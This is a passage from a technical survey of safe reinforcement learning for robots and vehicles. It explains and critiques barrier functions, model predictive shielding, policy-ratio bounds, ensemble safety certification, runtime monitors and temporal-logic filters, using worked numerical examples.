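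All these algorithms need a table over cell, automaton state and time. Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, avoid learning on such a table by having the agent choose between two policies before each episode. One pursues the task, and the other ignores it and learns to collect reward. The agent always pursues the task at first, then does so less often as it gathers evidence of how well that policy works. If the task policy succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the reward policy never completes the task, the agent must use the task policy in about 84 per cent of episodes to reach an overall success probability of 0.8. The guarantee therefore averages over the choice of policy, and an episode in which the agent chooses to collect reward may have no chance of success.

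### The delivery experiments

Aksaray and colleagues tested their method on an 8 × 8 grid. The drone must go to the pick-up point, then to one of two delivery points, then to its base, staying one time step at each. It has 20 time steps for each leg. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the reward for monitoring a cell is 10 in the best area, 1 in other areas and 0 elsewhere.

With a threshold of 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the drone completed the task in 341,060 of 400,000 episodes, or 85.3 per cent. It delivered to one of the two points in the first episode and later learned that the route to the other earned more reward.

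Over the same number of episodes, a standard Q-learner rewarded only for completing the task succeeded in 35.8 per cent. This shows how often an unprotected learner can fail before it converges, but the comparison is unfair because the Q-learner had no prior knowledge of the moves. A better comparison would be with a drone that follows the go-to policy until it has delivered and then spends its remaining time on monitoring. This drone would not need any actions removed, and Aksaray and colleagues don't report how much reward it would give up.

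They also varied the threshold and the assumed chance of slipping. The rewards are averages over the last 5,000 episodes.

| Assumed chance of slipping (true value 0.1) | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 54.1%, reward 205.8 | 69.0%, reward 195.9 | 83.9%, reward 193.9 |
| 0.15 | 75.8%, reward 175.4 | 90.2%, reward 176.7 | 95.5%, reward 155.5 |
| 0.20 | 93.6%, reward 141.6 | 98.1%, reward 144.1 | 99.0%, reward 130.6 |

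All nine rates are above their thresholds, so the gap in the proof did no visible harm here. Being too cautious about slipping, by setting ε too high, lowers the reward far more than a strict threshold does. With the correct ε, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the reward by 6 per cent. Doubling ε at a threshold of 0.7 lowers it by a third, and the drone then succeeds 99 per cent of the time, although the designer asked for only 70 per cent. The total reward lost to the constraint is unknown, because the paper shows the route of a drone without any task but not its reward.

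Longer windows greatly increased the reward. With ε = 0.15, extending each window from 20 to 40 steps raised the reward from 155 to 582, while only doubling the episode length. The success rates in these tests were 95 to 97 per cent, above both values that the text gives for the threshold (0.7 in one place and 0.85 in another).

### Spare time as a barrier function

A grid represents a robot only crudely, and none of these methods allows for a moving target. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses continuous positions and STL tasks with moving charging stations. It corrects each action with a control barrier function instead of removing actions.

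A control barrier function b is positive or zero in the states that the designer considers safe. The controller may let b fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so that it never becomes negative. For a timed visit, Yüksel and colleagues let b measure spare time. If the robot has to reach a region P within the remaining time τ,

b = τ − (distance to P + v · τ) / (u_max − d_max)

Here u_max is the robot's top speed, d_max is the greatest speed at which a disturbance such as wind can push it, and v is the target's top speed. The robot doesn't need to predict the target's path, because the term v · τ accounts for the target fleeing at full speed until the deadline.

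Suppose the robot can move at 2 m/s and the wind can slow it by up to 0.5 m/s, so it can always manage 1.5 m/s. A charger 12 metres away can move at up to 0.3 m/s, and the deadline is in 20 seconds. In the worst case the robot has to cover 12 + 0.3 × 20 = 18 metres, which takes 12 seconds, so b = 20 − 12 = 8. If the target could move at 1.5 m/s or more, b would be negative from any distance, because the robot could never be sure of catching it.

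When a task requires several visits, a search algorithm picks a sequence that meets every deadline in the worst case. Among such sequences, it gives priority to those with fewer repeated visits, which leave more time for learning. Each visit then gets its own barrier function, which subtracts the travel time of all the legs up to that visit from the time left before its deadline. Suppose a robot must reach a fixed charger 6 metres away within 20 seconds, and then an inspection site 15 metres further on within 16 seconds from now. The legs take 4 and 10 seconds, so the robot has 16 seconds to spare for the charger deadline but only 2 for the inspection deadline. The controller always uses the smallest of the barrier functions, which here is the one for the inspection site.

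If a task offers a choice, such as between two chargers, the controller picks the option with more spare time. The barrier functions given in the paper cover only arrival by a deadline. The paper doesn't explain how they handle a time window that opens late or a requirement to stay in a region for several steps, although one of its test tasks includes both.

### Correcting the learner's action

At every step, the learner proposes a velocity. The controller then solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest correction for which

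(rate of change of b) + γ · b ≥ −δ

and the total speed stays within u_max. The constant γ sets how quickly the robot may use up spare time. The slack δ is zero or positive and carries a heavy penalty, so the controller uses it only when no permitted speed would satisfy the condition otherwise.

For a fixed charger and γ = 0.1 per second, the robot from the first example may stand still while it has at least 10 seconds to spare. With 4 seconds to spare, it must approach the charger at 0.9 m/s or faster, and with no time to spare, it must approach at 1.5 m/s. If the learner proposes to move sideways at 1 m/s when 4 seconds remain to spare, the controller adds 0.9 m/s towards the charger and leaves the sideways velocity unchanged. The learner stores the reward with the corrected velocity instead of the proposed one, so it learns from what the robot did.

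The correction concerns only the present moment, whereas safety filters based on predictive control check a short plan. It takes little computation and works with any learning algorithm for continuous actions. The learner is model-free, as Yüksel and colleagues describe their approach, but the correction relies on a model in which the robot can instantly reach any velocity up to u_max. A car that has to turn first doesn't fit this model, and the paper leaves such vehicles to a more cautious barrier function that includes turning time.

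### How late the robot can be

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The robot's velocity is its input plus a disturbance, with known limits u_max and d_max.
- Each target's speed has a known limit.
- The robot starts with b at zero or above.

The theorem then states that b never falls below −δ/γ. Since b measures time, a robot with δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 would be at most 2 steps late. This bounds the delay but does not guarantee that the specification is satisfied. The size of the bound is also not known in advance, because the controller sets δ during the run and the theorem does not limit δ.

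The proof also leaves out the disturbance. The barrier function reserves some of the robot's speed to counter the wind, but the condition that the controller enforces does not account for wind, so the controller may not use the reserve in time. Suppose a fixed charger is 18 metres away, the deadline is in 12 seconds and the learner's proposed action is to stay still. The spare time is zero, but at full speed the robot would still arrive on time against a constant headwind of 0.5 m/s. The condition requires only 1.5 m/s at first, which the wind reduces to 1 m/s. As b becomes negative, the controller increases the robot's speed, but too slowly. The robot is still 3.5 metres away at the deadline, although the theorem guarantees that it arrives on time because δ has been zero throughout.

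Requiring the left-hand side to exceed its present limit by d_max/(u_max − d_max) would fix this, because the controller would then command the full 2 m/s as soon as the spare time ran out.

### Moving chargers

Yüksel and colleagues tested the method in two simulations with episodes of 300 steps. The learner used soft actor-critic, a deep learning algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as high returns. The learner's own goal was to reach and monitor an area.

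| Task | Satisfied during training |
|---|---|
| Visit either of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps | 99.56% |
| Reach moving target 1 by step 60 and stay 10 steps; reach moving target 2 between steps 150 and 180 and stay 10 steps; visit a moving charger in every window of 110 steps | 95.2% |

These rates are high for a learner that starts from nothing, but they fall short of the abstract's claim that the tasks "are satisfied throughout the learning process". In the harder task, about one episode in 21 broke the specification. Yüksel and colleagues say that the robot mostly arrived slightly late in these episodes, because its speed limit forced the controller to use the slack. The missing wind term could also cause late arrivals, and the paper has no test to distinguish the two causes.

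The only baseline is soft actor-critic without a task. It collected more reward than either constrained learner, and the learner with the harder task collected the least, since that task took up more of each episode. The paper shows this in curves averaged over 10 training runs but doesn't state the numbers. It also doesn't report how often the unconstrained learner happened to satisfy the tasks, or include a comparison with a learner penalized for late visits.

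Each episode starts at a random position from which the task is feasible. A simulator can place the robot there, but a real robot has to drive to its next starting position. Yüksel and colleagues mention that the method could treat this drive as one more timed visit.

### A bound from a tested policy

When slip probabilities or speed limits are unknown, a policy that already works can take their place. *SPoRt* (Safe Policy Ratio; Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts from a base policy with a measured failure rate and limits how far a new policy can depart from it.

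If N independent runs of the base policy all satisfy the specification, then with confidence 1 − β the policy fails with probability at most ε_base, where (1 − ε_base)^N = β. With 10,000 such runs and β = 10⁻⁷, the bound is 0.0016. A similar formula allows for some failures. In the experiment, about 10,000 runs gave ε_base = 0.009, which corresponds to roughly 45 failed runs.

The new policy must then satisfy one condition. In every state, it may choose no action with more than α times the probability that the base policy gives it. If α is 1.12 and the base policy turns left half the time, the new policy may turn left at most 56 per cent of the time. The probability of any particular run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, and each of the T actions contributes a factor of at most α. So every failing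 run becomes at most α^T times as likely, and adding up all the failing runs gives

P(failure of the new policy) ≤ ε_base · α^T

The bound holds for every policy within the ratio, including in each episode while the policy is still learning. It covers any specification that can be decided from a run of T steps. It requires no knowledge of the environment, but the starting positions and the environment must follow the same probabilities as in the tests.

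At every step, Cloete and colleagues' algorithm replaces the learner's distribution over actions with the closest one that stays within the ratio α. Only the replacement controls the robot, and the learning algorithm, a variant of proximal policy optimisation, takes it into account. Both distributions are bell curves, and the replacement must always be narrower than the base policy's distribution, because otherwise the ratio would grow without limit for extreme actions.

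In the test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard, and the learner tried to get there faster. Episodes had to have few steps because α^T grows so quickly, so Cloete and colleagues made the controller act ten times less often than usual. Once the base policy was good enough, they also cut the episode limit from 100 steps to 21.

| α | Bound on failure | Bound from 1,000 test runs | Mean time to goal |
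|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | about 0.025 | 14.0 steps |
| 1.12 | 0.1 | about 0.025 | 13.7 steps |
| 1.25 | about 1 | about 0.025 | not stated |
| 100 | none | about 0.025 | 12.0 steps |

At α = 1.12, the guarantee allows eleven times as many failures as the base policy's bound, and the trip is only 2.1 per cent shorter. The gain is small because, with this α, the centre of the bell curve can shift by at most about 0.11 of the base policy's standard deviation in any one direction. At α = 1.25, the guarantee no longer rules out any failure rate, although failures did not rise in the tests. Even the figure of 0.025 probably overstates the true rate, since 1,000 runs without a failure would still give a bound of 0.016 at the same confidence.

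In the tests, how the new policy learned also affected how often it failed. Cloete and colleagues took a policy already trained to drive straight at the goal, regardless of the hazard, and projected it in the same way. At α = 100 it took only 11.3 steps, but it failed far more often than the policy trained under the limit.

The certificate does not cover the base policy's training. Cloete and colleagues trained the policy with ordinary soft actor-critic, and it violated the specification several times before it was good enough to test. They suggest training it in a simulator or with the robot in a safety harness. If the simulator differs from the real world, however, the 10,000 test runs have to take place on the real robot. At a failure rate of 0.45 per cent, about 45 of those runs would fail.

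## Checking each learned action against a backup controller

SPoRt limits how far a new policy may depart from a tested one, but it doesn't predict where any particular action leads. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), a program uses a model of a robot's motion to simulate each learned action before the robot carries it out. The program tests whether a backup controller could still bring the robot to safety afterwards. If it could, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts for that step.

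### One simulated step, then the backup

Model predictive shielding, as Bastani calls the method, uses two sets of states. The safe set contains every state that the specification allows, such as all positions short of a barrier. The invariant set is the part of it in which the backup controller can keep the robot for ever, such as standing still at any of those positions. A state is recoverable if the backup controller, starting there, reaches the invariant set in fewer than N steps without leaving the safe set on the way. At every step, the program does the following:

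1. It simulates the learned action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup controller until the robot reaches the invariant set, leaves the safe set or runs out of steps.
3. If the robot reaches the invariant set, the program applies the learned action. In the other two cases it applies the backup controller's action.

Suppose a vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a barrier 24 metres ahead. Each step lasts one second. The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v.

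| Learned action | Speed after one step | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 m/s | 14 m | 10 m | accept |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 12 m/s | 13 m | 14.4 m | reject |

After the rejection, the vehicle brakes for one second, which leaves it at 5 m/s with 16.5 metres to go. It doesn't have to stop completely before the learner can propose another action. If the learner proposes the same acceleration again, the program accepts it, because the vehicle would reach 7 m/s with 10.5 metres left and could stop in 4.9 metres.

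The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the program accepts the learned action, the next state is also recoverable, because that is what the simulation tested. If the program rejects the action, the backup controller takes the first step of a route known to reach the invariant set safely, and the rest of that route is still available from the next state. If the robot is already in the invariant set, the backup controller keeps it there. So a run that starts in a recoverable state visits only recoverable states, all of which are safe.

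This argument holds for any learned policy, even a badly trained neural network. It assumes an exact, deterministic model of the robot, accurate perception of the obstacles, a backup controller with a proven invariant set, and a start inside that set. A short horizon N or a slow computer does not make the robot less safe, because the program treats an unfinished simulation as a failure, so the robot brakes more often than necessary.

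An inaccurate model matters because the shield lets the learner drive up to the predicted limit. In the example, accelerating at 1.5 m/s² is just acceptable, since it leaves 13.25 metres before the barrier and stopping from 11.5 m/s takes 13.2 metres. If a wet road reduces the real braking to 4 m/s², stopping takes 16.5 metres and the vehicle hits the barrier.

### The cart-pole test

Bastani tests the method on a simulated cart that must move right at a target speed of 0.1 while keeping a pole on top of it within 0.15 radians of upright. In the backup controller, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning brings the cart to rest with the pole upright, and a linear feedback rule then keeps them that way. The network needs no separate proof because the program simulates it before relying on it.

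The feedback rule needs a proof because even the smallest disturbance topples an uncontrolled upright pole. Bastani computes a region around the resting point and proves that the rule keeps any state that starts in the region inside it. The computation requires polynomial equations of motion. The cart-pole's equations are not polynomial, so Bastani approximates them and acknowledges that the guarantee no longer strictly holds.

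The proof for the feedback rule also has a gap. At every step, the rule steers towards the nearest resting point, which in this test is the cart's current position, so the target moves with the cart. A state inside the region around one resting point may lie outside the region around the next. Suppose the region is p² + pv + v² ≤ 1, where p is the cart's position relative to the resting point and v is its velocity. A cart with p = −0.5 and v = 1.1 is inside, because the left side equals 0.91. If the rule then adopts the cart's position as its target, p becomes 0 and the left side rises to 1.21, which puts the cart outside the new region. Keeping the same target until the learned policy takes over again would close the gap. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), which extends the method to random disturbances, stores the resting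 point as part of the backup controller.

The gap caused no failures in 100 random runs. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe even without a shield and travelled further than the shielded one. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy's safety probability dropped to essentially zero, while the shielded policy's stayed at 100 per cent. Bastani defines this probability as the share of visited states that are safe, but that share could not fall below 20 per cent if the first 200 steps were still safe. The figure is more likely the share of runs that stayed safe throughout.

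### A margin around the planned path

Bastani's shield either accepts an action or replaces it entirely. In the vehicle example it brakes hard when the learner asks for 2 m/s², although 1.5 m/s² would have been safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger had already proposed a gentler correction for linear systems in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018). Their controller solves an MPC problem at each step. It looks for a sequence of inputs that keeps the system within its limits and ends in a known safe set, called the terminal set, with a first input as close as possible to the learner's:

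minimise ‖u − v₀‖² over v₀, …, v_{N−1}

Here u is the learner's action and v₀ is the action the system applies. For the vehicle, v₀ would be 1.5. This problem includes the safety limits, whereas the event-triggered MPC of Lin and Baras only steers the system back to a reference.

Tube MPC adds a margin for disturbances. The controller plans a nominal path z, and feedback pulls the real state x towards it:

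input = v + K(x − z)

The tube is the region around z that contains every state the disturbances could produce. Suppose a robot's position changes at each step by its input plus a disturbance of at most 0.1 metres. With K = −0.5, the feedback halves the existing error before the next disturbance adds to it. The largest possible error is 0.1 metres after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and never exceeds 0.2. The nominal path therefore has to stay at least 0.2 metres from every wall and leave 0.1 metres of the available input for the feedback.

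This calculation assumes a known bound on the disturbance. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) allows unbounded disturbances, but the tube then contains the state only with a chosen probability.

### Five networks in place of a model

In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) also learn the model. Their method, X-MPSC, trains five neural networks to predict the next state and its uncertainty, and builds an ellipsoid from each network's prediction and uncertainty. Each network produces its own tube for the same sequence of inputs. All five tubes must stay within the limits and end in the terminal set.

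The most pessimistic prediction therefore sets the margin. Suppose a robot must stay short of a wall at 10 metres. If four networks' tubes end between 9.3 and 9.6 metres and the fifth reaches 10.1, the controller must change the plan. The networks' predictions tend to differ where training data is sparse, so the margin grows in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't grow if all the networks make the same error.

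As printed, each network's ellipsoid extends only one standard deviation for each new prediction. If a network's errors are Gaussian and as large as it predicts, the next state falls inside this ellipsoid 68 per cent of the time for a system with one state variable, and 9 per cent of the time for the cart-pole, which has four. Five overlapping ellipsoids cover more than one does, and the construction becomes more conservative over several steps because it adds up widths, while independent errors partly cancel. The margin is still thin for a method meant to contain every possible state.

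Before training, the networks need data from a controller that is safe but may perform badly. Gronauer and colleagues collect 8,000 samples per task, which would take 160 seconds on a robot recording 50 per second. These samples need not include accidents, whereas two of the baselines received data with deliberate violations so that they could learn to recognise danger.

The safety argument is the usual one for recursive feasibility, in which the controller can fall back on the rest of the old plan. Gronauer and colleagues call this argument an intuition and support it with experiments. It relies on four ingredients that the implementation only approximates.

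| Ingredient | In the argument | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | The five tubes capture the real path | Small networks, accurate only where data exist |
| Terminal set | The safe controller works everywhere in it | Spanned by earlier states for which the learned model allowed a plan |
| Feedback matrix K | Makes errors shrink | Every entry is 0.5 in all four tasks |
| No plan found | Finish the old plan, then switch to the safe controller | Reuse the old plan; after N failures in a row, replace the limits with penalties |

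The terminal set must grow for the learner to go far from where it started, but nobody checks that the safe controller can handle the added states. The value of K is also doubtful, because with the plus sign as printed, K = 0.5 would increase the error in the one-dimensional example by half at every step. Gronauer and colleagues also do not explain which of the five predicted paths the feedback follows when the robot reuses an old plan.

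If the learned model is wrong, the argument gives no guarantee, and the only evidence of safety comes from experiments. The tests covered a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-joint arm and a drone, each with five training runs. X-MPSC generally had far fewer violations over the whole of training than five other safe-learning algorithms, although one of them did about as well on the drone. Part of the difference may come from shorter training, since X-MPSC's underlying learner converges faster than most of the baselines. Its final return was slightly below that of Lag-TRPO, the baseline with the highest return. The gap was small for the cart-pole and the drone and larger for the pendulum and the arm.

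Adding a rough physical model, with parameters off by 20 per cent, cut the remaining violations about tenfold without lowering the return. Violations fell to zero for the pendulum and nearly to zero for the drone. In most cases the controller failed to find a plan in at most 2 per cent of steps, but in the worst case for the arm it failed in about 39 per cent.

The limits must form a convex region, such as a range of permitted angles. The space around an obstacle in the middle of a room isn't convex. The time to compute each plan also grows with the cube of the horizon. To keep computation manageable, Gronauer and colleagues use at most 20 neurons per layer and place limits on no more than two state variables.

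Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, criticise X-MPSC for planning through regions where its networks know too little, and report that it often fails as a result. Their filter, UPSi, permits a plan only where the networks largely agree. For each state variable it computes

noise variance / (noise variance + variance between the networks)

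and requires the average to exceed a threshold. With a noise variance of 0.04, networks that differ by a variance of 0.01 score 0.8, and networks that differ by 0.16 score 0.2. A threshold of 0.7 would allow the plan in the first situation only.

UPSi also widens the tube to cover the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics as locally linear, which X-MPSC ignores. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the system can reach, provided that the networks have negligible bias where they agree and do not underestimate the noise. They report that a simplified version of the method made exploration much safer than earlier neural-network filters did. The bias condition is an assumption and may not hold in practice, since five networks trained only on dry roads may agree on a braking distance that is wrong on ice.

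### When the world departs from the verified model

A robot can also test its model during the run, by comparing each prediction with what happened. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, start from a model whose safety they have proved with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. The model consists of the permitted control choices and the differential equations of motion. From it, a tool called ModelPlex derives two monitors:

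- The controller monitor checks, before an action, that the verified controller could have chosen it.
- The model monitor checks, after an action, that the observed change of state agrees with the equations.

In the adaptive cruise control example, a car must follow another without hitting it. The follower may always brake to open the gap, at a relative acceleration A. It may close in at a relative acceleration B for T seconds only if braking afterwards could still prevent a crash. This requires a remaining gap of at least r²/(2A), where r is the closing speed at the end of those T seconds. The test is the same as in model predictive shielding, but here it is solved in advance as a formula.

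Let A = 2, B = 1 and T = 1, and suppose the follower is closing in at 4 m/s. Another second of closing in would raise this to 5 m/s, and the follower would then need a gap of 25/4 = 6.25 metres. If the gap is now 20 metres, 15.5 metres would remain after that second, so the monitor allows the action. If the gap is now 10 metres, only 5.5 metres would remain, so the monitor forbids it. The monitor can be stricter than necessary. It permits a constant relative speed only when that speed is zero, so it forbids even a slow, steady approach from 100 metres away.

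While neither monitor reports a violation, the learner explores freely among the permitted actions, and the proof covers every state it reaches. Suppose the follower brakes for one second from a gap of 20 metres. The equations predict a gap of 17 metres, but the sensor shows 15. The model monitor reports a mismatch, and the learner may then choose any next action, including those the controller monitor forbids. Fulton and Platzer argue that a list of safe actions derived from a wrong model can no longer be trusted, and that the learner may find a better response.

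This freedom can lead to a crash that braking would have prevented. Suppose that after a mismatch the gap is 3 metres and the cars are closing at 3 m/s. Braking would still leave 0.75 metres, but the learner may choose to close in and hit the other car within the second. A designer who considers braking safer than the learner's choices could keep the restriction in place.

The proof applies only if every transition under a permitted action follows the model. After a mismatch, it applies again only once the car is back in a state from which braking is enough to avoid a crash. Suppose the mismatch leaves a gap of 1 metre at a closing speed of 3 m/s. The follower needs 2.25 metres to brake, so it will crash even if every later step matches the model. The monitor detects a mismatch only after it happens, so it cannot prevent a crash that the unmodelled event itself causes.

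Fulton and Platzer trained a Q-learner with and without the monitors, then tested the resulting policy from 12,848 starting states. In some experiments they added errors that moved the cars 2 units closer together with 5 per cent probability. "Fell behind" means the follower lost the car in front.

| Learner, after 100,000 training steps | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
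| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, errors added | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, errors added | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors thus remained useful when the proof no longer applied. Fulton and Platzer attribute all five crashes to the added errors. They also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes. When the probability of an error was 50 per cent, this reduced the number of starts that ended in a crash from 41 to 34. At 5 per cent, it made almost no difference.

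*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on this framework and points out that a program can extract a backup controller from a suitable safety proof, so the designer doesn't have to invent one separately.

### What a filter costs the learner

Later authors call all such checks safety filters, and engineers have long suspected that these filters reduce the learner's performance. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give the strongest recent result on this question, in both theory and measurement. They consider a perfect filter, which changes an action only if no controller could guarantee safety after it. They prove that a learner trained behind such a filter can achieve the same long-run reward as the best policy that is always safe.

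The best safe policy takes only safe actions, which the filter doesn't change, so its reward is the same with or without the filter. No filtered policy can get a higher reward than this, because all the actions it carries out are safe. The filter becomes part of the environment, so a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in this one. The result applies to training that has converged and doesn't guarantee that the filter speeds up training.

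Few real filters are perfect, because they allow an action only if their own backup controller could keep the system safe afterwards. If the vehicle's backup controller brakes at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The filter would then reject holding speed in the first example, although full braking could stop the vehicle in 10 of the 14 metres left. A better backup controller lets the learner take more actions at the same level of safety.

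Oh and colleagues tested a filter like Bastani's on a simulated car in two tasks: reaching a goal between pillars and circling at speed inside a square wall. The backup policy was a neural network trained to stop the car. The car never violated the safety requirement in five training runs per task, each lasting 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. The filtered learner's final return was at least as high as that of an unfiltered learner, and clearly higher in the circle task. Another filter, which needed less computation and used a learned estimate of safety instead of simulating the backup, allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered learner had.

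The car was simulated, and the filter also predicted its motion with a simulator, so the test leaves out the model errors that affect X-MPSC. The optimality theorem also doesn't strictly cover the tested filter, because a learned backup policy may miss some escape routes. The filter didn't reduce the return in the test, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that result.

When the dynamics are unknown, the guarantees become probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the model from data and bounds the probability of a violation, but still needs a linear backup controller and its invariant set from the start. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) needs only a cautious policy known to be safe. Its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the safety costs of the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of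 the costs still to come if the cautious policy takes over after the learner's next action, and checks the total against a budget. With a budget of 10 and costs of 6 so far, for example, the learner may act if the estimate is 3 but not if it is 5.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode respects the budget, and they test the algorithm on hardware. But the budget limits only the expected cost, so a single run can exceed it. For example, a policy with a cost of 0 in half its runs and 20 in the other half has an average cost of 10, so it meets a budget of 10.

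These proofs do not cover a robot that has no safe action left after a strong push. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a neural-network filter that makes the smallest correction it can when a safe action exists, and otherwise favours the action with the least predicted harm. They tested it in simulation on a humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk without touching a protected region representing a person. With the filter, the robot reached a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the return it earned without the filter. After a strong push, it gives up its balance and falls away from the person. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned estimate of safety is not a formal certificate, so the results show that filters can work on very complex robots but do not prove that they will.

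### Safe without finishing

Suppose the vehicle from the first example must also reach a loading bay within 4 seconds. The bay begins 12 metres ahead, and the specification is

G ¬barrier ∧ F[0,4] bay

If the backup controller takes over now and keeps control, the vehicle stops after 10 metres, 2 metres short of the bay. It can stay there safely for ever. The left half of the formula holds, but the right half fails after 4 seconds.

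Bastani's theorem still holds in this run because its induction doesn't require the learned policy to act at all. A backup controller that always stops the vehicle is safe but misses every deadline that requires the vehicle to move. The learned policy usually regains control once it proposes an acceptable action, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will ever happen. If a policy trained without the filter keeps steering the vehicle straight at a barrier between the vehicle and the bay, the filter will stop the vehicle in front of the barrier each time.

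Two experiments show this. When Bastani removed the part of the backup controller that brings a moving cart to rest, the filter could accept only actions that kept the cart inside the invariant set. The cart stayed safe in every run but hardly moved. Fulton and Platzer's monitored learner never crashed in the accurately modelled environment, but after 100,000 training steps it followed the other car steadily from fewer than 4 per cent of the starting states and fell behind from all the others. They claim that the monitors led to fewer cases of falling behind, but their figures show more than five times as many. Most of the starts that had ended in a crash without monitors now ended with the follower too far back.

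Training with the filter in place can help, because a learner that gets no reward while standing still has an incentive to avoid interventions. Oh and colleagues' car reached its goals, but their theorem guarantees the highest expected reward after convergence, not that the car will arrive by a given time.

A designer could instead count a missed deadline as a safety violation. *RECREG* (2026) extends filters that use a learned backup policy to regular safety properties, which are those whose violations a finite automaton can detect, including missed deadlines. If a missed deadline counts as a violation, the braking controller no longer qualifies as a backup. Standing 2 metres short of the bay is not an invariant state, because waiting there eventually misses the deadline. The backup controller would have to drive into the bay, and the proof would have to show that it arrives in time.

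## Judging whether a deadline can still be met

An agent moves at most one cell per step and must reach a goal by step 10. At step 5 it is six cells away, so it cannot arrive before step 11 and is certain to fail. A monitor that reads only the trace still reports "undecided" until step 10.

The monitor lacks a model of how the agent moves. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, supply one as feasible sets. There is one feasible set for each time step and each stage of the task, where a stage is the list of sub-tasks still open. The set contains every state from which some sequence of permitted inputs completes those sub-tasks on time. In the example, the feasible set at step k contains every cell within 10 − k cells of the goal. At step 5 the limit is five cells, so the agent is outside the set and the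 monitor can report the failure five steps earlier.

### One set for each step and stage

A computer finds the sets before the run by working backwards from the last deadline. Let X(k, I) be the feasible set at step k with open list I. Then

X(k, I) = { x : x breaks no rule in force at step k, and some input u gives f(x, u) ∈ X(k+1, I′) }

where I′ is the list I without the sub-tasks that the agent completes by being in x at step k. After the last deadline, every state is feasible if the list is empty, and none is otherwise. In the example, this gives only the goal cell at step 10, the goal and its neighbours at step 9, and so on.

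The stage matters once there are two places to visit. Let A be cell 0 and B be cell 6 of a long corridor, and suppose the agent must visit both by step 10, in either order.

| Step | Feasible cells, A and B open | Feasible cells, only A open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 to 10 | −10 to 10 |
| 2 | −2 to 8, except 3 | −8 to 8 |
| 4 | 0 and 6 | −6 to 6 |
| 5 | none | −5 to 5 |

At step 2, an agent in cell 3 could reach either place with five steps to spare, but visiting both takes nine steps and only eight remain. A monitor that checked each deadline separately would not detect that the agent can no longer meet both.

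During the run, the monitor only looks up whether the current state is in the right set. In one of Yu and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to visit three regions between seconds 5 and 20. The monitor reported one failing run at 13.5 seconds and another at 9.5, while a trace-only monitor would not have reported either failure until second 20.

In their room-heating example, the monitor can also report success early. The temperature must be between 20 and 25 °C at every minute from 10 to 15. If the room is between about 21.3 and 23.9 °C at minute 14, it will still be in range at minute 15 at any heater setting, so the monitor can already report "satisfied".

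In the same example, Yu and colleagues are less convincing when they present an alarm at minute 10 as earlier than a trace-only monitor's. In their model, the heater can hold any temperature between 20 and 25 °C, so the exact feasible set at minute 10 is that range. A room outside it has already violated the formula, and a trace-only monitor would report this at the same moment.

Once the state has left the feasible set, no input can meet the deadline, so even a correct early alarm comes too late to save it. A correction has to be made while the state is still feasible. The alarm is still useful when the task offers alternatives. Lin and Baras's grid robot, for example, could drop a path it no longer had time to finish and choose one it could.

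### A filter for timed formulas

*Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications* (Baird and Coogan, 2023) describes a filter that changes a nominal controller's proposed input û only if û would make a violation unavoidable. Filters for permanent safety do the same for forbidden states, but here the requirement is an STL formula φ that must hold from every step of an endless run. The filter must be able to decide whether φ holds at a given step using no more than a fixed number h of later steps.

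In the case study, the filter solves this problem at every step t:

minimise |û(t) − u(t)| over u(t), …, u(t+N−1)

subject to the following conditions:

- The states follow the model.
- φ holds from every step between t − h and t + N − 1.
- The state at step t + N lies in a persistently safe set S.

The objective includes only the current input. The later inputs serve to prove that a correct continuation exists. The conditions extend h steps into the past because an earlier event may have created an obligation that still has to be met.

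The set S contains states from which a known controller can keep φ true for ever. In the case study, an output y should stay between 0.9 and 1.1. It may leave this band if it returns within 2 seconds and then stays for 2 seconds:

¬(y in band) → F[0,2] G[0,2] (y in band)

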